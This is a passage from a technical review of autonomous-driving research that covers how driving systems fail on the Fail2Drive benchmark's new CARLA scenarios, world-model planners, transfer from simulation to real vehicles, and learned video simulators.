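*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, April 2026) is the most thorough test of new situations in CARLA. It has 200 short routes in 100 pairs and covers 17 new scenario classes. Both routes in a pair use the same place and traffic settings, but one contains something new, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would. Entrants may pretrain on any outside data, including images from the internet, but not on the benchmark's own scenarios or objects.

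Because everything else stays the same, the difference between the two routes measures the effect of the change. The benchmark also merges the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR) into their harmonic mean:

combined score = 2 × DS × SR ÷ (DS + SR)

The table gives averages over three runs. PlanT 2.0 and PDMLite-F2D use privileged information, and the other systems use sensors.

| System | Success rate, unchanged | Success rate, changed | Relative loss | Loss of combined score |
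|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 9.1% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 17.6% |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 7.7% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 15.1% |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 23.1% |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 16.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 25.0% |
| PDMLite-F2D (hand-written rules) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 1.7% |

The seven learned systems' success rates fell by an average of 22.8%, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 had the largest drop even though it received the exact position of every object, so better detection alone would not have prevented its failures.

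Relative losses are misleading when the starting score is low. TCP lost only 0.8% of its driving score, but that score started at just 24.7. For the same reason, Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the kinds of failure only for the four systems with combined scores above 70 on the unchanged routes.

| What the new situation requires | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
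| New behaviour | −46.6% | −64.2% | −43.9% | −59.7% | −53.6% |
| Steering around something unfamiliar | −27.1% | −32.2% | −30.6% | −44.4% | −33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something unfamiliar | −5.6% | −9.0% | −7.8% | −6.2% | −7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant | +4.1% | −5.9% | −2.2% | −13.7% | −4.4% |

Some unfamiliar situations require new behaviour, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or following people who are walking in the lane. When SimLingo had to follow pedestrians, its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit them in 87% of runs. It can also describe its driving in words, and it often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

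The 53.6% loss reflects both the difficulty and the novelty of the new task, because each blocked road is paired with the same road without any obstacle. In the steering group, the unchanged route already has a familiar obstacle that the car must pass, so the 33.6% loss there is a better measure of the effect of novelty alone.

The steering tests also show that the systems had learned to respond to particular CARLA objects rather than to the lack of space in the lane. PlanT 2.0 scored 100 at standard roadworks and 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0 when they removed the sign instead. The obstruction was still there in both cases.

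Stopping for unfamiliar things was much easier. Most systems still stopped at signs covered in snow or stickers. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ reacted more reliably to deer and zebras, whose long legs look a little like a person's, than to pigs and crocodiles.

### The picture of a road

In the hardest scenario, a wall blocks the road, and in four out of five cases it carries a full-size photograph of a road. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the wall to disappear. The four strongest systems all had combined scores near 100 on the unchanged routes and 0 with the wall. The combined score is a harmonic mean that is 0 whenever no run succeeds, even if the cars moved.

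The photograph did mislead SimLingo, which relies on a front camera. It planned a path along the road in the picture and detected a car there. In another run, it reacted to the wall but crashed while trying to drive around it.

The photograph can't fully explain the failures, because TransFuser++ has lidar, which measures a solid surface whatever picture is on it, and PlanT 2.0 receives no images. Every system also failed the fifth case, a plain brick wall. None of them had learned to stop for a large, unfamiliar object.

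Even familiar objects could cause this failure. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score and TransFuser++ lost 26.7%. In one run, TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive on at full speed.

### What Fail2Drive leaves open

PDMLite-F2D lost very little, but this doesn't show that hand-written rules generalise, because Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended the older rule-based expert, PDM-Lite, to cover their new scenarios. The result does show that software with exact positions can solve the routes. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) later tested the extended expert on scenes it had no rules for. In one set, a vending machine stuck out into the lane, and the expert hit it in every run, although there was always room to pass.

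Bulat and colleagues also show why the driving score alone can't measure robustness. They moved two parked cars closer together until the gap between them closed, and counted the four narrowest gaps as blocked. TransFuser++ and a newer system, TFv6, stopped in all 12 of these runs and averaged driving scores of about 40. SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 but scored 52.2, because the score also rewards distance driven. Fail2Drive's success rate corrects for this by counting any run with a collision as a failure.

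Their alternative is decision accuracy:

decision accuracy = ½ × (share of clean passes where the car fits + share of stops where it doesn't)

A car that always stops scores 0.5. Across the tests that included situations where the car should stop, the rule-based expert scored 0.74 and TFv6 scored 0.60. Several systems that stopped reliably at a blocked gap rarely waited for a gap in oncoming traffic.

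None of the seven learned systems in Fail2Drive plans with a latent dynamics model, so the benchmark doesn't show whether such planners generalise better. *AutoAgent0* (2026), from October, lists results for five more systems, none of them latent-dynamics planners: TFv6, BridgeDrive, BevAD, SparseDriveV2 and AlignDrive. The best of them, BridgeDrive, succeeded on 95% of unchanged routes and 75% of changed ones. The newer systems drive better than the original seven in both conditions, but on changed routes they lost an average of 22% of their success rate, almost exactly as much as the original seven.

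### Planning for the worst case

Filos and colleagues had addressed the same problem in 2020. Their CARNOVEL benchmark trains on ordinary driving in Town01 and tests on roundabouts, hills and turns at unusual angles. They also proposed robust imitative planning, which uses an ensemble. Each network in it estimates how likely an expert would be to drive a given path. The planner looks for the path y that maximises

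minₖ log qₖ(y ∣ x)

where qₖ is the probability density that network k gives to the path. A second term, left out here, rewards paths that end near the goal. The minimum means that a path is only as good as its lowest rating.

Suppose that a car reaches a roundabout and three networks rate two paths, with numbers closer to zero meaning more likely.

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst |
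|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 |
| Slowly around the island | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

Two of the networks treat the roundabout as an ordinary crossing. Going straight has the better average rating, but the worst-case rule rejects it because of the third network's low rating.

The table shows the success rates on CARNOVEL. DIM uses a single network of the same type.

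| Method | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIM | 74% | 70% | 20% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic network | 69% | 75% | 6% |
| Ensemble, average | 84% | 98% | 38% |
| Ensemble, worst case | 87% | 88% | 42% |

The worst-case rule more than doubled DIM's success rate at roundabouts, but averaging across the networks worked about as well. Most of the gain seems to come from using several networks, and much less from the worst-case rule. The method still failed most of the roundabout tests because it can only choose among paths that at least one network might produce.

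Disagreement between the networks also gave useful warning in the four seconds before a crash. In a second version, an expert specifies what to do whenever the disagreement is too large, and the software learns from the answer. This method resembles DAgger but requires fewer answers from the expert. Success improved with the number of answers, although the networks could forget what they had learned earlier.

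The networks in robust imitative planning predict what an expert would do rather than what would happen next, so the method doesn't use a world model. Imitation-based planners that can estimate their own uncertainty may therefore provide some of the benefits people hope to get from world models.

### Repairing the model or the policy

After a change, an agent with a world model can fail because the model predicts badly or because the policy chooses badly. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *AdaWM*, try to work out which is the larger problem and retrain only that part. At each step of retraining, they update the model if

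D(P, P̂) > C × D(π, π₀)

and otherwise update the policy. D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. P stands for what really happens in the new task and P̂ for the model's predictions, π is the current policy, π₀ is the policy before retraining, and C is a constant.

In the theory, the policy's error is its distance from the best policy for the new task. Nobody knows that best policy in advance, so the algorithm instead measures how far the current policy has moved since retraining began. That distance starts at zero, so the first update goes to the model if the model has any error. The rule is a reasonable way to divide training between the model and the policy, but it doesn't really measure the policy's error.

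The researchers trained an agent in CARLA to turn right in moderate traffic, using a bird's-eye view, and then retrained it for an hour on each new task. The table shows the success rates.

| Retraining | Roundabout | Right turn, dense traffic, new town | Left turn | Left turn, dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 32% | 28% | 35% |
| Policy only | 72% | 63% | 61% | 61% |
| Model only | 60% | 48% | 68% | 63% |
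| Alternating | 52% | 50% | 60% | 58% |
| AdaWM | 82% | 66% | 72% | 70% |

Before retraining, the agent succeeded on 68% of the familiar right turns but only 28% of left turns in the same town with the same amount of traffic. The world model alone was not enough to carry the skill over to left turns. Retraining only the policy worked better for the first two tasks, but retraining only the model worked better for left turns, so neither part was the main source of failure in every task.

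AdaWM beat the better of these two options by 3 to 10 points. That is a fairer measure than its much larger lead over UniAD and VAD, which Wang and colleagues did not retrain. They also compared values of C on the same four tasks, and success at the roundabout fell to 45% at C = 100. AdaWM needs practice in a new situation, so it can't help a car the first time the car encounters that situation.

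### Faulty sensors and aggressive traffic

A world model can partly detect faulty sensors. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, define surprise as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and the predictor's, which DreamerV3 already calculates in training. When an input produces unusually high surprise, the agent looks for a set of inputs that agrees better with the prediction and ignores the rest. Training with randomly missing inputs prepares the agent to drive without some of them.

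The tests in CARLA covered three tasks, including stopping at a stop sign, with noise, glare, jitter or delay affecting up to five inputs. The ordinary DreamerV3 agent's reward fell fastest, often to near or below zero. The agent that used surprise to filter its inputs lost much less reward. Another version, for cars with a single sensor, rejects badly corrupted images and drives using the model's predictions until the images improve.

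In the tests with several sensors, at least one input always worked, and Zollicoffer and colleagues reported rewards instead of driving scores. A more basic difficulty is that real emergencies are surprising too. Suppose the model predicts a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead, with a standard deviation of 2. A faulty reading of 32 metres and a correct reading of 8 metres, each with a standard deviation of 1, both produce a surprise of 18.3 nats. If the car ahead has just braked hard, ignoring the most surprising sensor would be the wrong response. The CARLA tests did not combine corrupted sensors with unexpected events on the road, so they don't show how often this mistake would happen.

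*GraphWorld* (2026) tests a world-model planner on recordings of real driving with artificial bad weather. The planner's average collision rate was 0.17% in snow and fog and 0.16% in rain, compared with 0.30% to 0.36% for SparseDrive, the planner it builds on. Bad weather still roughly doubled GraphWorld's collision rate, which was 0.08% on clean images. GraphWorld also outperformed other planners in scenes with deliberately aggressive traffic, but all of these results are open-loop.

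### Predicting consequences and copying actions

There are good reasons to expect planners with a world model to generalise better than imitators. CARLA's standard demonstrations don't include waiting at a fully blocked road, so an imitator has nothing to copy. A world-model planner could predict the results of driving on, swerving and stopping, and find that only stopping avoids a crash. Although the situation calls for a new action, the prediction relies on a familiar fact, that cars can't pass through solid objects. In presenting Raw2Drive, Yang and colleagues make the related claim that reinforcement learning can reduce the causal confusion and distribution shift of imitation, but they tested Raw2Drive only on CARLA's standard scenarios.

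The argument assumes that the model would recognise the new object as solid. A learned model has examples of collisions with particular cars, pedestrians and barriers rather than a general rule about solid objects, and its encoder may leave out a hay bale if nothing like one mattered in training. PlanT 2.0 had the obstacles in its input and still drove into them. A latent dynamics model trained on the same scenes could make the equivalent mistake and predict open road beyond the wall. Searching over plans would not help then, because the planner would rely on that prediction and choose to drive on.

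*AutoAgent0* offers some indirect evidence, though it uses hand-written rules instead of a learned model. It checks the paths proposed by an existing driving system for collisions and other problems, using a separate detection of the scene. If no path passes, a vision-language model proposes a recovery manoeuvre, such as braking, reversing or going around the obstacle, and the software checks that too. Tests on SparseDriveV2 added these parts one at a time and averaged the results over changed and unchanged Fail2Drive routes.

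| Version | Success rate | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checks on each path | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With a more accurate scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| Full system with the exact scene from CARLA | 90.3% | 0.110 |

Checking the consequences prevented most collisions, which supports the argument. But the success rate rose only once the system also had a more accurate scene to check the paths against. Recovery manoeuvres then raised it further. The additional detectors and the vision-language model bring in knowledge that SparseDriveV2 lacks, so the checks don't account for all of the improvement. The recovery decisions also take seconds, which is a long time on a real road.

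Evidence from learned world models is weaker. Planners that compare predicted futures did better in the earlier rain test, but it was not a controlled comparison. Further practice helped SAFER only in the towns where it practised, and AdaWM's agent could not turn left reliably until it had practised left turns. These results suggest that a world model generalises little beyond the situations its data cover, and that searching for new plans helps mainly when the model already represents the new situation correctly.

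Researchers could compare an imitator and a latent-dynamics planner directly by training both on the same recordings with the same encoder, then running both on Fail2Drive's pairs. Gerstenecker and colleagues keep a public leaderboard that accepts new entries, so anyone with such a planner can test it.

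## Transfer from simulation to real roads

Robustness tests in CARLA change the scene but keep the simulator's cameras, car physics and scripted drivers. On a real street, all of these change at once. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) defines the reality gap as the difference between something in simulation, such as a camera image or a car's behaviour, and its real counterpart. Because of this gap, software can pass in simulation but fail on the road (false confidence), or fail only in simulation (a false alarm).

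### Three parts of the reality gap

For a planner, simulation differs from real roads in three main ways: the data from its sensors, the car's response to its commands, and the behaviour of other road users. In the earlier notation, p(x ∣ s) describes the sensor data, and p(s′ ∣ s, a) describes the other two, because the state after an action depends on both the car and the road users around it.

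Sensing can fail on real roads because CARLA has few kinds of object. For example, a policy that has learned to stop a safe distance behind every vehicle in the simulator may stop too close to a real lorry with steel pipes sticking out over the tailgate, because it detects the lorry but not the pipes.

A car can respond differently on a wet road than in CARLA because rain doesn't make the road slippery in the versions built on Unreal Engine 4. Suppose a policy driving at 15 m/s has learned to start braking 16 metres behind a stopped car. If its car decelerates at 8 m/s², it stops after 14 metres. On a wet road where it can decelerate at only 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 metres, so it hits the stopped car at about 8 m/s.

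Real drivers may not behave like the scripted ones in simulation. Suppose a self-driving car needs 4 seconds to pass a parked van, and an oncoming car is 50 metres away, travelling at 10 metres per second. If the oncoming car holds its speed, as the policy has learned to expect, it arrives after 5 seconds. If an impatient driver accelerates at 2 m/s², it arrives after 3.7 seconds, while the self-driving car is still in the oncoming lane. CARLA's aggressive junction traffic can cause the opposite error, because a policy trained on it may wait for a gap when a real driver would have let it in.

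### Driving well and ranking correctly

Transfer from simulation can mean that a policy trained in a simulator still drives well on real roads, or that the simulator ranks policies in the same order as real-road tests would. A simulator can rank policies correctly even if none of them drives well on real roads. For example, if every policy's success rate is 30 percentage points lower on real roads, the order stays the same, but even the best policy may be unsafe.

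In robotics, for example, *DREAM* (2026) rebuilt a robot arm's workspace in simulation and compared three policies on each of two tasks. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on both tasks, but in five of the six cases its success rate was 7 to 14 percentage points too low. Such a simulator could still help in choosing between policies, though with only three to rank, a random order would be right one time in six on each task.

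An ordinary rank correlation treats all swaps alike, whether the simulator reverses two nearly equal policies or a good one and a bad one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation:

MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ vᵢⱼ

N is the number of policies. If the simulator ranks policies i and j in the wrong order, vᵢⱼ is the difference between their real success rates. Otherwise it is zero. With only two policies, ranking them in the wrong order gives 0.02 if their real success rates are 80% and 78%, and 0.40 if they are 80% and 40%.

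### A small car in four set-ups

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) measures the gap between simulation and reality using a small robotic car on indoor tracks and digital copies of the car and tracks in the Unity game engine. It tests an end-to-end network that steers from camera images, and a modular system that finds obstacles with a lidar-like depth sensor and plans a path around them.

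In the vehicle-in-the-loop set-up, the real car drives around the room, but the software receives simulated sensor data for the car's current position. In mixed reality, the software receives real sensor data with simulated obstacles added. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving its lane. The hard track had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it.

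| Set-up | Sensor data | Car | End-to-end, hard track | Modular, hard track | End-to-end, new room | Modular, new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Simulated | Simulated | 5 of 5 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Vehicle in the loop | Simulated | Real | 5 of 5 | 2 of 8 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mixed reality | Real, with simulated obstacles | Real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
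| Fully real | Real | Real | 0 of 5 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

On an easier track, neither system failed in any set-up. On the hard track, pure simulation ranked the two systems in the wrong order. The end-to-end network failed every run in simulation but none in reality, while the modular system failed none in simulation but half in reality, so the MMRV is 0.5. Putting a real car in the loop didn't correct the order, but mixed reality did, reducing the MMRV to zero.

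Sensing explains most of the difference between the simulated and real results. The end-to-end network was trained on almost 180,000 real camera images, so the simulator's images differed from its training data. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, simulated images scored 0.21 against real ones in the obstacle tests, and mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The average depth error was 11 centimetres in simulation and 4 in mixed reality. Given the exact positions of the obstacles, the modular system passed all eight runs on the hard track in both simulation and reality, so its real failures came from its perception.

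The simulated car also responded differently from the real one. Given the same throttle commands, it travelled 30% further. Its left-turn circle had a 45% smaller radius, and it needed 12% less distance to brake. The reported average speeds are hard to interpret, because the simulated car was reportedly slower yet covered more ground in the same three seconds. The vehicle-in-the-loop set-up cut the distance error to a centimetre, which is unsurprising because its simulated car copies the real car's tracked position.

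Differences between simulation and reality in sensing and response both affect the path the car takes. On the hard track, which is 4 metres across, the end-to-end network's simulated path deviated from its real one by up to 3.25 metres. In mixed reality, the deviation was 0.30 metres. For the modular system, the deviation was 1.37 metres in simulation and 0.84 metres in mixed reality.

The study used few runs, low speeds and a simulator with fairly simple graphics. Its obstacles stand still, so it doesn't test how other road users behave. A policy trained in CARLA would face the opposite problem to this end-to-end network, because the real images would be unfamiliar.

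### How often studies compare simulation with reality

The October 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues covers 235 peer-reviewed studies published since 2018 that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real tests of driving software. Of these, 132 (56%) directly compare simulated results with matching real ones. The real data are often recordings, which have the limits of open-loop evaluation. Only 55 of the 235 studies (23%) used comparison results in which the scene, sensing and control were all real, and five of those relied on recordings alone.

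The studies also tend to measure the gap's early effects, on sensing and driving, rather than its final effects on safety. The review found 107 that compare sensor data or perception and 96 that compare driving behaviour, but only 34 that report safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three cover sensing, behaviour, vehicle response and safety together. A more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash, so a study that measures only image quality can't show that the simulator's results have become more reliable.

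In the review, 84 studies address only sensing, 21 only the car's response and 15 only traffic behaviour, although many others cover traffic along with other topics. The review excluded work that only trains driving software without addressing the gap between simulation and reality, and it counts publications rather than assessing how well the methods work.

*Sim2Val* (2025) takes events such as junctions, bends and stops from real road tests of an end-to-end policy and reruns them in simulation. Each run replays 2 seconds of the recording, and the policy then drives for 8 seconds. Measures such as the distance to the nearest road user correlated highly with those from the real drives. This supports using the simulator for short, ordinary events, but because the study tested only one policy, it doesn't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

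### Randomised and translated images

Domain randomisation varies the simulator instead of making it realistic. Each practice run uses new random colours, textures, lighting and camera positions, so that a real street may look like one more variation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) introduced the idea in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*. Their network trained only on unrealistic simulated images, yet located real objects on a table to within about 1.5 centimetres.

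Designers can randomise physics too, such as the grip of the tyres. But a policy that can't tell how slippery the road is may learn to drive as if every road were icy. Designers also have to think of each variation in advance, since randomising the lighting won't prepare a policy for drivers who speed up to close a gap.

Image translation is meant to make the simulator's images look realistic. A network learns from separate collections of simulated and real images to change the style of a simulated image while keeping its layout. It then translates the simulated training images, and the policy trains on the translated images with their original steering labels.

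Wayve, which later helped to develop MILE, had an early success with this approach. In *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018), Bewley, Rigley and colleagues trained the translator and the policy together, using steering labels only from a simulator. Their car then followed lanes on real rural and urban roads. Lane following depends little on what other drivers do, so it mainly tests the transfer of sensing.

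*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) combines translated images from simulation with real demonstrations on a miniature car. A large network trained on both completed all four routes of a physical track. The network trained on real demonstrations alone completed fewer, so the simulated images helped.

Image translation can also introduce errors. If the translator removes a pedestrian from an image that is still labeled with braking, the policy learns to brake for no visible reason. And translation doesn't correct the simulator's physics.

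### Passing only an abstract scene to the planner

Another approach is to give the policy a map of the road instead of the camera image. In *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction*, Müller, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) used a perception network to mark the road in each image. The policy used this map to choose points to drive towards, and a separate controller followed them. After training in CARLA, the policy drove a one-fifth-scale truck on two continents without further training.

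Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, applied the same principle to a full-size electric van. Their policy learned by reinforcement learning in CARLA, without a world model. On the van, the system works in four steps:

1. A network labels each pixel of the front camera image as road, lane marking, vehicle and so on.
2. A geometric formula projects the labels onto flat ground, which gives a bird's-eye view of 20 by 20 metres.
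3. The policy uses this view, the route and the van's current motion to choose a speed and a path curvature.
4. A controller converts the speed and curvature into pedal and steering commands for this particular van.

The last step matters because the same steering command has different effects in different vehicles. In CARLA's default car, a turn with a radius of 10 metres takes 23% of the maximum steering angle. The van is longer between the axles and its wheels turn less far, so 23% would give a radius of about 24 metres and the van would run wide. The controller instead calculates the angle as

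steering angle = arctan(distance between axles × curvature)

which comes to 52% of the van's maximum. Calibrating the camera and controller took about 30 minutes.

The policy first trained on CARLA's exact bird's-eye view for about a million steps, then on the projected view for another 500,000. The projected view matched the exact view poorly, with an overlap of 0.35 for the road surface and below 0.01 for vehicles and pedestrians, where 1 is a perfect match. In CARLA, the success rate fell from 57% for the original policy to 27% for the version that could run on the van.

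The van nevertheless followed a car successfully in 18 of 20 trials, avoided an obstacle in 16 of 20 and handled a stop sign in 15 of 20. These rates are higher than in CARLA because the tasks were much easier. Each trial tested one situation at no more than 15 kilometres per hour with a safety driver, and all the trials took place on one day. The results show that a policy trained in CARLA can control a real van in simple situations, but they do not show that it can handle ordinary traffic.

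Huang and colleagues also drove the van with a policy trained using a simpler reward. At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 16 of its 20 trials, compared with 4 for the main policy. The main policy had also done better in CARLA, but only by 8 successes to 6 in 30 runs, and none of the failures there involved a stop sign. The policies ranked in the same order in CARLA as on the van, but the CARLA results gave little indication of how large the difference would be on the van.

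Their paper includes a mathematical guarantee, which in simplified form is

return on the road ≥ return in CARLA − C₁ε₁ − C₂ε₂ − C₃δ ÷ (1 − γ)²

where ε₁ is the error in labelling the image, ε₂ the error in following the policy's commands, and δ the difference between the distributions of bird's-eye views in training and on the road. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. With their discount factor of γ = 0.98 and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is about 50. C₃ is then 2, so a δ of just 1% takes away 2 × 0.01 × 2,500 = 50 points, and the guarantee promises nothing. It also has no term for the behaviour of other road users.

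*Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) focuses on the vehicle's response. It keeps a real vehicle aligned with a virtual one, so a policy trained in simulation can drive the real vehicle without fine-tuning. In tests, the real vehicle stayed close to the virtual one, but the paper leaves higher speeds to future work.

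### Rebuilding real places

DriveE2E recreates real junctions in CARLA. Yu and colleagues used tracking software to turn video from high roadside cameras into a path for every road user. They based the layout on detailed maps, satellite images and street photographs, and matched the signals and weather to the recordings. They report 91% similarity to the real junctions for lanes but only 50% for the surrounding buildings.

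Cameras mounted high up capture road users that a car's own cameras would miss. Removing the road users hidden from the test car's cameras raised VAD's driving score from 62.3 to 65.9 and UniAD's by about a point, but slightly lowered TCP's. A reconstruction made from a car's own recordings may therefore be a little too easy for some systems.

Rebuilding the layout did not make the images realistic enough for perception. A network trained on the rebuilt junctions scored 0.632 at detecting vehicles in those junctions, but only 0.129 on real images from nuScenes. The same kind of network scored 0.591 when trained on nuScenes. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to differences in the sensor data. They also point out that similar drops occur between real datasets recorded with different cameras, so not all of the drop is due to simulation.

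The recorded traffic also causes failures. In one test, VAD pulled away too slowly and the vehicle behind ran into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. The researchers haven't compared the benchmark with driving on the real junctions, partly because the same traffic never occurs there twice.

### Fine-tuning on real data

After a network has learned the basics in simulation, fine-tuning continues its training on a smaller set of real data. In robotics, Bousmalis, Irpan and colleagues (2017) trained a robot on a mixture of simulated and real grasping attempts in *Using Simulation and Domain Adaptation to Improve Efficiency of Deep Robotic Grasping*. The robot needed up to 50 times fewer real attempts to reach the same performance as with real data alone.

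A robot can drop an object thousands of times without hurting anyone, but a car can't safely practise crashing on real roads. Recordings of real driving contain very few crashes, so fine-tuning on them teaches a network little about the consequences of serious mistakes, although it can correct the network's perception and its handling of everyday traffic. Fine-tuning may also make the network forget rare situations that it encountered only in simulation.

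### What a world model learns from CARLA

A latent dynamics model fitted to CARLA learns the simulator's scripted traffic and physics as well as its images. Realistic images can help its encoder recognise a real scene, but they don't change its predictions of what happens next. In the earlier braking example, image translation could make the wet road look perfectly realistic, and the model would still predict that the car stops after 14 metres.

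Policies without a world model also learn from CARLA's physics. However, Lin and Sun (2025), in *Revealing the Challenges of Sim-to-Real Transfer in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods with a learned model are particularly sensitive to the gap between simulation and reality because the model can overfit the simulator's dynamics. Their experiments used simulated robots, so they are only indirect evidence about driving. Model exploitation, in which a planner favors plans that benefit from the model's errors, is another concern. If the model overestimates how well a car brakes in the rain, plans that brake late will score too highly.

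A better model of CARLA doesn't correct the mismatch between CARLA and real roads. Suppose the model misplaces up to 1% of the probability compared with CARLA, and CARLA misplaces up to 5% compared with the road. The model can then misplace up to 6% compared with the road. For reversals of up to 1 point, the earlier formula gives a safe horizon of 5.1 steps, or about half a second. A perfect model of CARLA would raise this only to 5.5 steps.

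One advantage of a world model is that engineers can check it against recordings of real driving before it controls a car. They can compare its predictions with what other drivers did next, find errors that came from training on CARLA's traffic, and retrain it on the recordings without needing a reward. However, retraining on recordings of careful driving would leave its predictions about crashes largely as they were after training in CARLA.

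Lin and Sun propose another way to combine simulated and real data, using a separate encoder for each that feeds a shared latent space. Identical readings can then lead to different latent states if, for example, the real ground is covered in snow and the simulated ground is dry. A learned function also converts real latent states into simulated ones and gives an estimate of the gap between simulation and reality.

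Apparently no one has published a test of a CARLA-trained world-model planner driving a real car. Huang and colleagues also write that work on world models has not put simulator-trained reinforcement learning policies on physical vehicles. Khanzada and Kwon use "zero-shot transfer" to mean transfer to another CARLA town, as does *InDRiVE* (2025). The *InDRiVE* world-model agent succeeded on 75.7% of drives in Town01 and 73.2% in Town02. The Town02 drives test the agent on new streets, but with the same simulated physics.

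The closest results come from work that didn't use CARLA. In *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2021) trained a Dreamer agent in another simulator and ran it on a small real race car with lidar. The car drove timed laps, so the agent didn't have to predict other drivers. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy that reached a commercial driver-assistance system, but its simulator was built from real driving data.

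### From a CARLA score to a real road

The argument that a planner with good CARLA results will drive well on real roads has five premises:

1. The planner drives well in CARLA using only information that a real car would have.
2. The tests include the kinds of situation that the car will meet on the road.
3. Real sensors describe the scene to the planner about as well as CARLA's do.
4. The real car responds to commands as the planner expects.
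5. Other road users react to the car much as CARLA's traffic does.

The first premise is false for Think2Drive and SAFER, which use privileged information, but true for Raw2Drive. The second is doubtful because learned systems lost more than a fifth of their success rate on Fail2Drive's new situations. The third is often false, but researchers can measure the problem on recordings and reduce it with real data. The fourth is the easiest to satisfy, at least at low speed, as the van's short calibration shows.

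The fifth premise matters most because it has the least evidence. The small car avoided stationary obstacles, the van drove in isolated low-speed tests, and DriveE2E's traffic doesn't react. Engineers can't calibrate a model of other drivers in half an hour, because people drive differently from one city to the next and may change their behaviour around a self-driving car. A planner that compares predicted reactions depends directly on this premise, even if its sensors and brakes are perfect.

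CARLA can rank planners correctly even if all its scores are too high, as long as the gap between simulation and real roads doesn't hurt a better planner so much that it falls below a worse one. But the small-car experiment shows that two systems can respond to the same gap in opposite ways. A planner that searches for plans in a model of CARLA's traffic could lose more performance on real roads than one that copies human drivers, so CARLA could rank the two in the wrong order.

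## World models used as simulators

Developers can avoid some of CARLA's differences from real roads by training a simulator on recordings of real driving. A learned simulator is a world model that generates sensor data, usually video, for training or testing a separate driving policy. Its streets and traffic resemble those in the recordings. But the recordings contain very few crashes, and a safety test depends on the simulator predicting crashes correctly.

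### Driving inside generated video

Suppose a developer wants to test whether a policy can pass a parked van while a car approaches from the other direction. The test starts with about a second of real footage from a car approaching the van. The policy uses this footage to choose a path. The world model then generates the next few images from the footage and the path, with the van closer and the oncoming car larger. The policy uses these images to choose its next path, and the loop repeats. Within a few seconds the policy is driving on generated video alone, so prediction errors can compound as in any rollout.

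The table compares this with CARLA. The two speeds are those of ReSim and of comma.ai's simulator, both described below.

| | CARLA | Learned simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Artificial images and scripted drivers | Images close to real footage, but objects can change or vanish |
| Control | Scripts can place each road user exactly | The model follows paths, layouts or text only approximately |
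| Speed | Slow for large-scale training | From 30 seconds of computing per second of driving down to 0.4 |
| Repeatability | Exact replay is possible | Outcomes vary with the random noise behind the video |
| Crashes | A physics engine computes the contact | The video depicts the contact |

The most important difference for safety tests is that CARLA keeps a record of every vehicle's position and shape, which its physics engine uses to detect collisions. A video model usually has no such record. Any crash appears only in the images it generates, and it may draw one car sliding through another instead. A person or a second network has to recognise the crash before it can count in a score.

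### Why dangerous driving can look safe

Vista, an openly available video model from 2024, was trained almost entirely on safe driving. It depicted only 9% of the crashes in the earlier dashcam test.

Suppose a policy makes five fatal mistakes in 100 tests, and the simulator has a 9% chance of showing each crash. The chance that it shows none of them is 0.91⁵, or 62%, so the developer will probably see a perfect result. Training in such a simulator is also risky, because the policy can learn that a dangerous manoeuvre is harmless, which is a case of model exploitation.

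Vista can rate a plan by how uncertain its predictions for that plan are. Yang, Chitta and colleagues point out in *ReSim* (2025) that this method has trouble with some kinds of bad driving, such as leaving the route. If the model fails to show a planned swerve and instead shows the car staying on the road, its uncertainty can be low even though the plan is dangerous.

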